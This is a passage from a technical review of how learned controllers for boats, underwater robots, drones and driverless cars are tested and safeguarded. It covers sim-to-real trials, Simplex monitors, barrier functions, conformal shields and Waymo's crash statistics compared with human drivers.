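| Wrong actuator model and a 0.1-second delay in position data | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

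If each condition counts as one experiment in simulation and another in the field, 23 of the 28 experiments had no failures.

The actuator model was wrong because it left out a limit on how quickly thrust can change. The vessel's motor controller changes the thrust gradually and can take about two seconds to go from full reverse to full ahead. The manufacturer's software is proprietary, so Batista and colleagues had to identify the limit by measuring the signals sent to the motors. They then trained one network without the limit to test its effect. In the field, that network kept oversteering. It turned the vessel through 123 degrees more than necessary on an average approach, compared with 10 degrees for the main network under normal conditions, and used about twice as much energy.

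The position delay caused no failures by itself, and neither did large random errors in the target position. Batista and colleagues therefore advise teams to model the actuators accurately before adding more realistic noise. This is good advice for their vessel, which receives a new target estimate twice a second and can correct an early error as it gets closer. A vehicle that has to react to a single detection of an obstacle could not make such corrections.

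The gap that Batista and colleagues report between simulation and field results may understate how often the two differed. They define it as the average absolute difference between matched results, but their published values equal the difference between the two averages, where opposite errors cancel out. In the last row of their table, the gap is 0.07, or one trial in 15, because the vessel missed five targets in simulation and six in the field. If these were all different targets, the simulation gave the wrong result for 11 of the 15.

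The added-weight conditions also match poorly between the simulation and the field trials. In the harder condition, the researchers moved the simulated vessel's centre of gravity 20 cm to the side. In the field, they attached a 5.2 kg weight 20 cm off centre. On a vessel of about 36 kg, this moves the centre of gravity by only 2.5 cm, which is within the 5 cm covered in training. The field trials therefore support a weaker claim than the simulated ones.

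In five further field trials, the vessel had to find real bottles with its own camera. It collected 35 of 40 without help. The other five drifted out of the search area, and an operator had to steer the vessel to them. This was mainly because the hand-written software that chose the next target stopped tracking a bottle soon after it left the camera's view, which further training of the controller would not have fixed.

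### Underwater vehicles

An underwater vehicle can move and turn in every direction, its drag is hard to measure, and it may carry different equipment on each mission. In *Learning to Dock*, Chang, Vivekanadan and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 docking attempts per payload for each network. With 3.5 kg on board, networks trained without a payload controlled the vehicle's position about as well as networks trained with up to 5 kg. Training with a wide range of payloads helped only at 7 kg, and only a little.

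This suggests that a controller can cope with extra weight just by continually correcting its position. But Chang and colleagues used the same simplified drag formula for training and testing, so they did not test what happens when the formula is wrong.

Roche, Van Mooy and colleagues (2026), in *CORL-AUV*, tested this on a real 26 kg vehicle. They trained networks with three different models of drag:

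- a standard formula that treats the vehicle as a box with the same mass and inertia
- a formula fitted to measurements of how the real vehicle slows down when its thrusters stop
- a neural network trained on detailed calculations of how water flows around the vehicle.

Each controller drove the vehicle five times along three sides of a 4 m square in a fairly calm bay in the US Virgin Islands. The controller trained with the flow calculations strayed 19 per cent less from its path than the controller trained with the box formula, and its thrusters worked 31 per cent less hard (both figures are medians).

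The difference was much larger in a tank test with 0.9 kg added to the stern. For this test, the researchers trained new controllers while varying the vehicle's volume and balance over ranges they calculated would cover the extra weight. The controller trained with the flow calculations reached all 15 waypoints in five runs, and the other two reached none. The researchers had expected the controller trained on the measured drag to succeed, because it had scored almost as well in simulation with the wider ranges as without them.

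Roche and colleagues suspect that the two simpler models failed because they treat each direction separately. In such a model, the vertical drag is

vertical force = *k* × vertical speed

When the vehicle moves straight ahead, its vertical speed is zero, so the model gives no vertical force. A real vehicle with an uneven shape may be pushed up or down as it moves forward. Domain randomisation can make up for a wrong number in the model but not for a missing force like this one, because any value of *k* times zero is still zero.

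The payload test used only one controller for each drag model, so luck in training may explain part of the difference. To rule this out, the team would have to train several controllers with each model and test them all.

In *AquaOrbit*, Yao, Leng and colleagues (2026) gave a 16 kg underwater robot the harder task of circling a target marked with a printed tag while keeping the tag in view of its camera, even if something blocked the view for several seconds. During training, they varied the drag from half to one and a half times its estimated value, a much wider range than for the Crazyflie, because they did not know the real drag well.

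In a second simulator, the robot completed 20 of 20 trials with a fixed target and 20 of 20 with a moving one. In an indoor pond 1.8 m deep, it completed 29 of 35:

| Path in the pond | Completed |
|---|---|
| Ellipse | 7 of 8 |
| Figure-eight | 9 of 11 |
| Circle with changing depth, view sometimes blocked | 5 of 6 |
| Circle with changing depth, moving target | 8 of 10 |

All six failures happened in the pond. If the pond trials had been no harder than the simulated ones, the chance of this would have been less than 1 in 100. Some of the paths were different, but the sim-to-real gap is probably real. Three of the failures happened at the lowest point of the path, where the robot touched the floor, tipped and lost sight of the tag. Yao and colleagues do not list the pond floor among the conditions they varied in training. In a fourth failure, the target approached too quickly, and in a fifth,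 the tag fell off its mount.

The loose tag was hardly a fault in the controller, but a team should decide before the trials which failures it will count, because it is easy to excuse each one afterwards. Yao and colleagues count all six failures, which makes their results more useful than a video of successful runs. They also acknowledge that they had no independent measurement of the robot's position and ran no trials in open water.

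### What failure rates the trials rule out

The last column of this table gives the failure rates that each set of trials rules out with 95 per cent confidence, assuming independent runs. It uses the exact formulas because the 3/*n* bound is only approximate for a small number of trials.

| Trials | Runs | Failures | Rules out failure rates above |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR, ten drones at two speeds | 20 | None reported | 14% |
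| Surface vessel, 12 conditions with the correct actuator model | 180 | 1 | 2.6% |
| Surface vessel, any one condition without a failure | 15 | 0 | 18% |
| CORL-AUV, extra weight, best controller | 5 | 0 | 45% |
| AquaOrbit, all pond trials | 35 | 6 | 31% |

Even the best of these figures is far from the one failure per million hours that the drone team wanted to show. The 2.6 per cent figure also applies only if all 12 conditions are equally common, and real vessels spend less than a twelfth of their time with one thruster at half strength.

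The developers of each system chose the test conditions, and none of the studies drew them from an operational profile. Some of the conditions were difficult. Batista and colleagues deliberately damaged their vessel's steering, and Yao and colleagues blocked their robot's view. But developers have usually trained the network to handle the problems they test for. An independent team might have chosen other conditions, such as a closer pond floor or a faster current.

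Small trials are much better at comparing designs than at showing that a design is reliable. With the extra weight, one CORL-AUV controller completed all five runs and another completed none. This is strong evidence that the first controller is better at this task, but five runs are far too few to show that it is reliable. The trials also revealed mistakes in the simulators, such as a missing delay or force.

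### Success outside the training ranges

Several of these controllers worked in conditions outside their training. The surface vessel's network was trained with thrust losses of up to 10 per cent, but it reached all 15 targets when one thruster lost 30 per cent of its thrust, and 14 of 15 when the loss was 50 per cent. RAPTOR flew with mismatched propellers. These results are encouraging because a controller that failed as soon as conditions went beyond its training ranges would be dangerous on any real vehicle.

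But a successful test outside the training ranges doesn't show how much further the controller can go. The toy network that learned from winds of up to 5 m/s commands an angle only 0.7 degrees too small at 6 m/s, but 7.5 degrees too small at 10 m/s. A team that tested it only at 6 m/s might wrongly conclude that it copes well with stronger winds.

RAPTOR shows a similar decline in simulation. Its training drones could produce thrust of at most five times their weight. When the network controlled a simulated drone with a limit of about 12 times its weight, the drone remained stable but had a substantial height error. When its thrust was limited to five times its weight, the drone followed its path very well. The error must become unacceptable for some missions at a thrust limit between five and 12 times the weight, but two tests are not enough to locate that point.

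A drone's thrust-to-weight ratio limits how weak a propeller can become before level hovering is impossible. To hover level, a drone with four evenly spaced motors needs each one to produce thrust equal to a quarter of the drone's weight. If the drone's maximum thrust is *r* times its weight, a weakened propeller must still produce at least 1/*r* of its normal maximum. That is 26 per cent for the drone in the propeller test, whose *r* is about 3.9, and 57 per cent for the original Crazyflie, whose *r* is about 1.75. With one propeller at 40 per cent, the first drone could in principle still hover level but the second could not, although both can run the same network.

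A particular controller's limit lies inside that outer limit. To find it, a team has to increase the fault step by step until the vehicle fails, preferably with a safety net or a cheap vehicle. In the surface vessel's one miss with the main network, the right thruster was at half strength and the vessel could not turn sharply enough to the right, even though the network was already commanding full reverse on that side. The team could use this result to set a limit on thrust loss, or to keep the vessel far enough from obstacles that it has room to come round again, as it did in that trial.

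## Monitors and backup controllers during operation

Run-time assurance is a design in which a simpler, trusted monitor checks the learned component during operation and overrides it when safety is at risk. For example, if trials show that a vessel needs extra room near obstacles, the monitor can enforce that distance while the network steers. This design can help even in untested conditions, provided the monitor detects the danger in time and has a safer action available.

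### Switching while there is room to stop

The best-known form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system runs. It has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe (here, the neural network), a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches control between them.

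*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup controller does not have to perform the network's task. For example, a network may fly a drone through a forest while its backup can only brake and hover. The backup's simpler task makes it much easier to verify.

The difficult part is the timing. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup, starting there, can keep the vehicle safe from then on. The monitor has to switch while the state is still recoverable. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 10 m/s, its backup can brake at 5 m/s², and the brakes take effect 0.2 seconds after the monitor decides to switch. The drone then needs

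speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) = 10 × 0.2 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 12 m

If the monitor intervenes only when the wall is 11 m away, the drone hits it at 3.2 m/s. The right distance for intervening depends on the drone's speed. At 5 m/s, the drone needs only 3.5 m to stop.

Even 12 m is too little if the network accelerates the drone towards the wall during the delay. At 5 m/s² for those 0.2 seconds, the drone reaches 11 m/s and needs 14.2 m in total to stop. A common remedy is to shrink the set of recoverable states by the most that the state can change in one time step, and to switch to the backup controller as soon as the vehicle leaves this smaller set.

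Engineers disagree about how much they have to prove in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that puts most of the verification work into the backup and the switch, and another that assumes nothing about the backup and checks plans in flight. In the second approach, before each network command takes effect, the monitor calculates where the drone would go if it followed that command for one step and the backup from then on. If that path is safe, the monitor allows the command and stores the backup part of the path. Otherwise, the drone follows the path stored one step earlier, which the monitor has already checked.

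Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that such checks can replace a proof that the backup controller is safe. In one of their case studies, neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands still kept groups of simulated F-16 aircraft from colliding. The checks still need a correct model of how the aircraft move.

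A sudden switch from the neural network to the backup controller can jolt the vehicle. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes mixing the two controllers' commands and shifting the weights gradually. This works for braking but can be dangerous for steering. If the network steers left around a tree and the backup steers right, the averaged command sends the vehicle into the tree.

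### Changing the command as little as possible

A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. It is a formula *h* that is zero or positive while the vehicle can still stay safe. The vehicle may use up its safety margin, but only at a limited rate:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −γ*h*

The constant γ sets how fast the margin *h* may shrink. Near the boundary, *h* is almost zero, so it can decrease only very slowly, and it never becomes negative.

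For the drone and the wall, let *d* be the distance to the wall at the moment a command takes effect, *v* the speed towards the wall, and *u* the commanded acceleration towards it, between −5 and 5 m/s². A suitable barrier is the distance left over after full braking:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/10

The distance shrinks at rate *v* and the speed changes at rate *u*, so *h* changes at the rate −*v* − *vu*/5. Putting this into the inequality gives a limit on the command:

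*u* ≤ 5(γ*h*/*v* − 1)

A safety filter then sends the motors the permitted command that is closest to the network's own. With γ at 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the limits are:

| Distance when the filter decides | *h* | Highest permitted acceleration towards the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 32 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² (no restriction) |
| 27 m | 15 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 22 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 17 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
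| 12 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

If the network commands a constant speed, the filter starts braking at 22 m and gradually brakes harder, whereas the Simplex monitor would brake fully at 12 m. A larger γ makes the filter behave more like the monitor. With γ at 5 per second, it first slows the drone at 14 m. The filter is smoother but intervenes earlier, so it reduces performance more when the network would have braked in time anyway.

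### A learned barrier for a quadrotor

A single wall is easy to handle because one formula gives the stopping distance. A real quadrotor has to tilt before it can brake, so its margin also depends on its tilt and rotation. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (Bhave and Khound, 2026) trains a neural network to calculate *h* instead. The network's inputs describe the vehicle relative to one obstacle, so the same network can be used on any map by running it once for each obstacle.

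The filter is only as good as this barrier. Wherever *h* is close to zero, some command within the vehicle's limits must satisfy the inequality. Bhave and Khound checked this for three simulated vehicles:

| Vehicle | Method | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Point moving in a plane | Proof for each of 1,583 tiny regions | 99.6% |
| Aircraft moving in a vertical plane | Proof for each of 1,431 tiny regions | 97.2% |
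| Quadrotor, general motion | Calculation at sampled states | 99.98% |
| Quadrotor, not rotating | Calculation at sampled states | 99.1% |

For the two simpler vehicles, each successful proof covers a whole region, but the regions were sampled at random, so the percentages are estimates of how much of the range is safe. For the quadrotor, there is no proof over any region. The choice of inputs strongly affected the results, and only 69.6 per cent of the non-rotating states passed with an earlier set that left out part of the drone's orientation.

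The quadrotor then flew in simulation among one to four spherical obstacles. None of the 576 runs that started at rest ended in a collision, which by the 3/*n* bound rules out collision rates above about one in 190 for such runs. In another 288 runs, Bhave and Khound started the drone close to an obstacle and moving towards it. Braking could have prevented a collision in 103 of these. The barrier rated 48 as safe, and none of those ended in a collision.

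The barrier did not achieve this alone. The theory assumes that the filter acts continuously, but the simulated drone held each command for 0.05 seconds. Bhave and Khound therefore added a check, which they did not verify, that simulated each command forward and braked if the result looked unsafe. Without the check, the drone collided in five of the 576 runs. When the check ran without the barrier, the drone collided in 10 or 23 of 288 runs, depending on how far ahead the check simulated.

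A conventional hand-designed barrier with well-chosen settings was equally safe in these tests, although it rated only 27 of the fast starts as safe. The learned barrier's advantage was therefore the greater freedom it gave the drone. All the obstacles in the tests were stationary, and the filter used the simulator's own equations of motion.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

A barrier depends on the wall's position, which a perception network may get wrong when the camera image is unlike anything in its training data. Detectors of unfamiliar input are designed to flag such images. They calculate a score, such as the image's distance from the nearest training examples or the disagreement between several networks, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

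Even a low false-alarm rate causes many false alarms, because the detector runs on every frame. At 20 frames a second it checks 72,000 frames an hour, so a rate of 0.1 per cent gives 72 false alarms an hour. A drone that hovers for five seconds after each one loses six minutes of every hour, and a car that brakes hard after each one on a motorway would soon cause a crash.

Most of the alarms would also be false. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 95 per cent of those. In a million frames it raises 95 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Only 9 per cent of the alarms are correct, so an operator would quickly learn to ignore them.

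Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar frames. The monitor can instead wait for ten alarms in a row, but this takes 0.45 seconds, so the drone near the wall would have to start braking 4.5 m earlier. Waiting also prevents fewer false alarms than it seems to, because successive frames tend to cause the same false alarm.

False alarms can be dangerous. Duracz, Chandy and colleagues (2020) designed a monitor that keeps drones out of no-fly zones. In *The Assurance Monitor Pattern*, they warn that unnecessary corrections can make a safe and stable vehicle unstable.

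A team can also monitor the conditions around the vehicle instead of the image. For a self-parking car, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, combine measurements of light, weather and speed with evidence about the training data and tests to calculate how likely the object detector is to work correctly at that moment. This score is easier to interpret than a distance between images, but it covers only conditions that the car measures.

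The rules behind such a monitor need checking too. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used simulated runs to learn the limits of the car's operating envelope, but two of their published rules contradict each other. Under some light and visibility conditions, one rule puts all speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the envelope, while the other puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it unless the rain is heavy.

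A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs can also raise false alarms and miss wrong outputs. RAPTOR flew well with propellers it had never trained with, so grounding it would have been a mistake. The ACAS Xu networks steered aircraft into collisions in ordinary encounters within their training range, which the detector would not have flagged.

### Conformal prediction and a taxiing shield

Conformal prediction makes a network give a set of possible answers instead of one. The set is large enough to include the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The method works for any network, but an inaccurate one will need large sets.

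The method uses calibration examples, which have known answers and were not used in training. For each example, the team calculates an error score, such as 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true answer. Suppose there are 99 scores, sorted from lowest to highest, and the 95th is 0.8. For a new image, the set contains every answer with a score of 0.8 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.2. If the network assigns probabilities of 0.70 to "straight", 0.25 to "left" and 0.05 to "right", the set contains "straight" and "left".

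The guarantee requires the new image and the other 99 to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling all 100 would not change how likely the series was. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95. Exchangeability fails if the 99 images come from the morning and the new one from the evening.

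*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses such sets in a shield for TaxiNet's taxiing task. A shield is a monitor that removes unsafe actions from the controller's choices. This one allows a turn only if it is safe for every position and heading in the set. For instance, if the aircraft may be heading either straight or left, the shield could forbid a further left turn.

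Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on a small simulated robot in place of the aircraft. They collected 5,500 camera images, used 15 per cent of them for calibration, and calculated outcomes over up to 30 steps. The shield generally reduced the chance of leaving the taxiway compared with one that used only the network's single best answer. But raising the coverage from 95 to 99 or 99.5 per cent made the sets larger, and the shield then often found no action that was safe for every answer in the set. Scarbro and colleagues call this being stuck, and did not study what the aircraft should do next. At the higher settings, the aircraft completed its task less often than without the sets.

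The 95 per cent guarantee applies to each image separately, so over 30 images the true state will fall outside the set 1.5 times on average. It is also an average over conditions, so coverage can be much lower in some of them. If nine images in ten are bright, with 99 per cent coverage, and the rest are dark, with 59 per cent, overall coverage is still 95 per cent.

Scarbro and colleagues proved a limit on the chance of failure over a whole run, but only for an aircraft that has perfect perception and never gets stuck. If the shield accepts actions with up to a 10 per cent risk, the strictest setting they tested, the limit after 30 steps is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96 per cent. The real chance of failure may be far lower, but the proof does not show that.

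Distribution shift weakens the coverage guarantee. If 90 per cent of images come from the calibration conditions and 10 per cent from new ones, coverage is at least 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 per cent, even if the network is always wrong in the new conditions. If every image comes from new conditions, no coverage is guaranteed. The team can recalibrate with images from the new conditions, but it needs the correct answer for each image, and the vehicle has to avoid serious damage until then.

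The shield itself also causes some shift, because it changes where the aircraft goes and therefore which images the camera takes. Scarbro and colleagues suggest running the shielded aircraft in simulation, recalibrating on the images it collects, and repeating. They have not yet tested whether this restores the guarantee.

### Early signs of losing control

*Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) cites outdoor flights at up to 28 m/s in which a barrier function kept a quadrotor within a set volume of airspace. According to the paper, however, such barriers usually limit position or tilt and ignore rotation rates and motor speeds, so the drone can still start to tumble inside that volume.

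A drone close to losing control takes longer to recover from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. After a gust, for example, a damaged drone wobbles for longer than a healthy one, so each measurement of the wobble is more like the one before it. Researchers measure the effect by the correlation between a signal and the same signal one reading earlier. This correlation approaches 1 as the system nears instability.

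In *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* (2026), van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested such signals on drones by cutting the tips off propellers. An autonomous quadrotor made 247 flights of about a minute each, with no damage or with 10 or 15 per cent of one blade missing, in still air and in wind from a large fan. It consistently lost control at about 30 per cent damage, and sometimes at 15 per cent during demanding manoeuvres. A second quadrotor with a human pilot made 120 hovering flights with up to 55 per cent damage. Neither drone had a neural-network controller, but the method needs only rotor speeds, so it could monitor a drone that does.

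The correlation rose with damage. A random value from the damaged autonomous drone was higher than one from the undamaged drone 59 per cent of the time at 10 per cent damage and 76 per cent of the time at 15 per cent. With a useless signal, it would be higher 50 per cent of the time. An alarm based on a single value would therefore often be wrong, although the comparison includes undamaged rotors, which weakens the signal. In wind, 10 per cent damage was hard to tell from the effect of the wind.

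The 247 flights show that the signal responds to damage, but none ended in a crash, so they don't show how much warning it would give before one. The researchers calculated the signal after the flights rather than during them. It may be most useful between flights, as a reason to ground a drone for inspection. It does not identify the fault or show how close the drone is to losing control.

The other Delft study did measure warning times, using recordings in which four quadrotors lost control 91 times. In most of these, the drone spun so fast that delays in its motors made it tip over. A detector combined several correlation signals:

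| Drone | Losses of control with a well-timed warning | Normal flights with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 56 g | 48 of 49 | 1 of 6 |
| 265 g | 34 of 34 | 2 of 11 |
| 480 g | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| 510 g | 4 of 4 | 1 of 13 |

The researchers kept the alarm thresholds they had chosen for the 265 g drone, so the two heavier drones are the harder test. On the 56 g drone, four neural-network detectors each raised the alarm before the dangerous manoeuvre began in 6 to 32 of the 49 flights. The new detector did so in one flight.

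Ninety well-timed warnings out of 91 is a very good result, but false alarms in five of 31 normal flights would be too many for routine use. The false alarm on the 480 g drone is partly excusable because the drone's rotor speeds were oscillating in a way that often leads to loss of control. On the 56 g drone, warnings came on average about 0.44 seconds before loss of control. Van Beers and colleagues consider this enough time to prevent the loss, but they have not yet used a warning to rescue a drone in flight. There is no such warning before a sudden failure such as a collision.

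### How much trust a monitor replaces

A good monitor can greatly reduce the testing a network needs, though supporters of run-time assurance sometimes go further and argue that it removes the need to trust the network at all. Suppose the network needs rescuing once per 1,000 hours and the monitor fails in one rescue out of 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the vehicle has an accident once per million hours. By the 3/*n* bound, 3,000 hours without a rescue are enough to support the claimed rescue rate, whereas testing the whole vehicle directly would take 3 million hours without an accident.

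Even with a monitor, the network's reliability matters. If the network fails every hour and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000, there is an accident every 1,000 hours on average. The network and the monitor must also fail independently. Suppose the network fails only once every 1,000 hours, but one in 100 of those failures has a cause that also disables the monitor, such as a dirty lens. These shared failures alone cause an accident every 100,000 hours, ten times the target rate of one per million hours.

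Shared sensors make such failures likely. In the self-parking car, emergency braking starts when the object detector detects something within a critical distance. The detector is a neural network, so if it misses a pedestrian, the emergency brake does not activate either.

A monitor can allow for sensor errors if their maximum size is known. Suppose the drone's speed reading may be 1 m/s too low and its distance reading 1 m too high. At a reading of 10 m/s, the monitor has to assume a speed of 11 m/s, at which the drone needs 14.3 m to stop. Adding 1 m for the distance error, it switches to the backup controller at 15.3 m instead of 12 m. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, note that barrier functions that allow for sensor error in this way may not exist if the error is too large. For example,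 with a distance error of 20 m in a room 15 m long, the monitor could not classify any position as safe.

Designers usually argue that the monitor should have its own sensors. A laser rangefinder can detect a wall that a neural network processing camera images has missed, and its distance readings can be interpreted without a neural network. The argument is strong for detecting walls and the ground, but weaker when the monitor has to tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag, because it may then need a perception network too.

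*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex guarantees safety only if the backup and the monitor run correctly in every control cycle, so a crash of the operating system they depend on removes the protection. A separate processor reduces this risk but adds weight and uses more power.

### Landing, surfacing and stopping

The Simplex argument assumes that the backup can reach a safe state and stay there. How realistic this is depends on the vehicle. These made-up but plausible cases show how long the backup has to work:

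| Fallback | Time needed | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Drone lands from 60 m at 1 m/s | 1 minute | Motors, height measurement, a clear place below |
| Underwater vehicle surfaces from 200 m at 0.5 m/s | 7 minutes | Buoyancy or thrusters, open water above |
| Underwater vehicle returns 3 km to the ice edge at 1.5 m/s | 33 minutes | Thrusters, battery, navigation, obstacle avoidance |
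| Car brakes gently from 108 km/h at 3 m/s² | 10 seconds | Brakes, steering, 150 m of clear road |

Landing is a good fallback over an empty field but not over a motorway. Hovering while an operator looks for a better place drains the battery, so the monitor has to trigger the hover while there is enough charge left to hover and then land. Designers can plan routes that always pass near a safe landing place. These measures don't help a drone that has lost control, which may need a parachute.

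In open water, an underwater vehicle that has surfaced can float with its motors off. Under ice, it can't surface, so it has to turn back while it still has enough battery to reach open water. Its backup then has to navigate for half an hour without satellite positioning, which takes more than a simple controller. Some designers accept that the vehicle may not return, and have it rest against the underside of the ice and send out sound pulses until people find it. This risks losing an expensive vehicle, but does not endanger anyone because nobody is on board.

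Of the three vehicles, a car can stop fastest, but stopping in a traffic lane is unsafe, and braking hard can cause a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 108 km/h brakes at 8 m/s², and the driver 30 m behind, travelling at the same speed, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first while travelling 43 km/h faster. If the first car brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the second driver can stop in time by braking at 8 m/s², but the first car needs 150 m to stop instead of 56 m.

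Car designers match the response to the danger. The car can brake hard for an obstacle directly ahead, slow down gently for a doubtful sensor reading, and pull over if a fault persists. Pulling over is the safest of these on a busy road, but the backup controller must find a gap in the next lane and steer into it, which is much of what the network was doing.

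## Accidents and operating records

Driverless cars now operate in real traffic every day, so researchers can count how often they crash. The robotaxi company Waymo has the largest record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The record covers the whole system, including the hand-written software and the remote staff who advise a car when it needs help, so it does not measure the neural networks alone.

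### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It calculates this benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates, both excluding freeways. Because crash rates differ between districts, Waymo gives more weight to those where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

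| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's count but not for uncertainty in the human crash rate.

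Waymo's cars do best at intersections, where they had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. They had seven injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93. The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes (88 instead of 169), which make up nearly half of Waymo's total.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in the preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. Companies have had to report much smaller bumps than people report to the police, so a raw count would make driverless cars look worse than they are. The researchers therefore read the description of each crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person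 would have reported it.

Of 736 crashes, 159 definitely or possibly met this test, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars. The Waymo cars drove about 50 million miles, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

Sixty-four crashes are too few to say much about each type. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, 91 per cent below the human rate. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo car 13 times, 40 per cent below the human rate, but the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, slightly above the human rate, with an interval from about a third of that rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo's longer record has nine cyclist injury crashes, clearly fewer than the 65 expected at the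 human rate.

### Serious injuries and deaths

Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes, airbag crashes and serious-injury crashes than the benchmark, and they have now driven enough miles to rule out chance as the explanation. A poor benchmark could still explain part of the differences.

The IIHS comparison covers too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on surface streets, which is about one in the 50 million miles compared. Waymo's cars had none over that distance, but human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

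At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo counts three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so at most three were fatal, unless there were others for which it has not obtained the police report. Human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15 per cent of the time. Waymo considers its mileage too small to test for a difference in deaths. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, which Waymo has almost reached, applies only to a fleet with no deaths.

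### Objections to the benchmark

The choice of human benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would raise the lower figure to about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from location, because Teoh and colleagues used the average for the urban area, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive.

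Waymo's weighting is reasonable, because a car that works in dense traffic should be compared with people who drive there, but it has a large effect on the result. Waymo's rate of 0.67 in San Francisco is 90 per cent lower than the weighted human rate, but would be 64 per cent lower than the corrected IIHS figure.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, so beating it does not make a car safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human-driven Uber trips in San Francisco as a stricter comparison. Waymo had then reported only about a million driverless pilot miles to the California regulator.

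Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also says that no public data on taxi or ride-hail drivers cover enough kinds of crash. Newer cars crash less than old ones, but this explains little of the difference. In an insurance study covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90 per cent fewer than recent models. How Waymo compares with a careful driver is still unknown.

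Many driverless cars are also empty, so they have no occupants to injure. Nobody was on board in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS comparison. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that someone was injured in 28 per cent of crashes for all driverless cars, 44 per cent for driverless cars with someone on board and 66 per cent for human-driven cars. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 per cent of the gap in injury rates between driverless and human-driven cars.

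Waymo answers that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, including people outside its car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82 per cent, the same as crashes that caused injuries. The airbag figure is a strong argument that the cars crash less, but empty seats still affect the injury figures.

Another weakness is that the companies write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang had a language model classify them and compared the results with other fields in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the damage location indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these from the text. Teoh and colleagues also relied on such descriptions, although they took airbag deployments from a separate field. Even if they missed half of the crashes that a reasonable person would have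 reported, Waymo's rate would be 2.56 per million miles, still 37 per cent below the human rate.

### Companies without published mileage

Waymo's results do not apply to its competitors. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), American companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless cars from Cruise, which General Motors owned, but could not calculate a crash rate.

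Jang compared the proportions of different types of crash, which does not require mileage data. Across all companies, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Excluding the company with the most crashes, the figure was 14 per 100, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 45.

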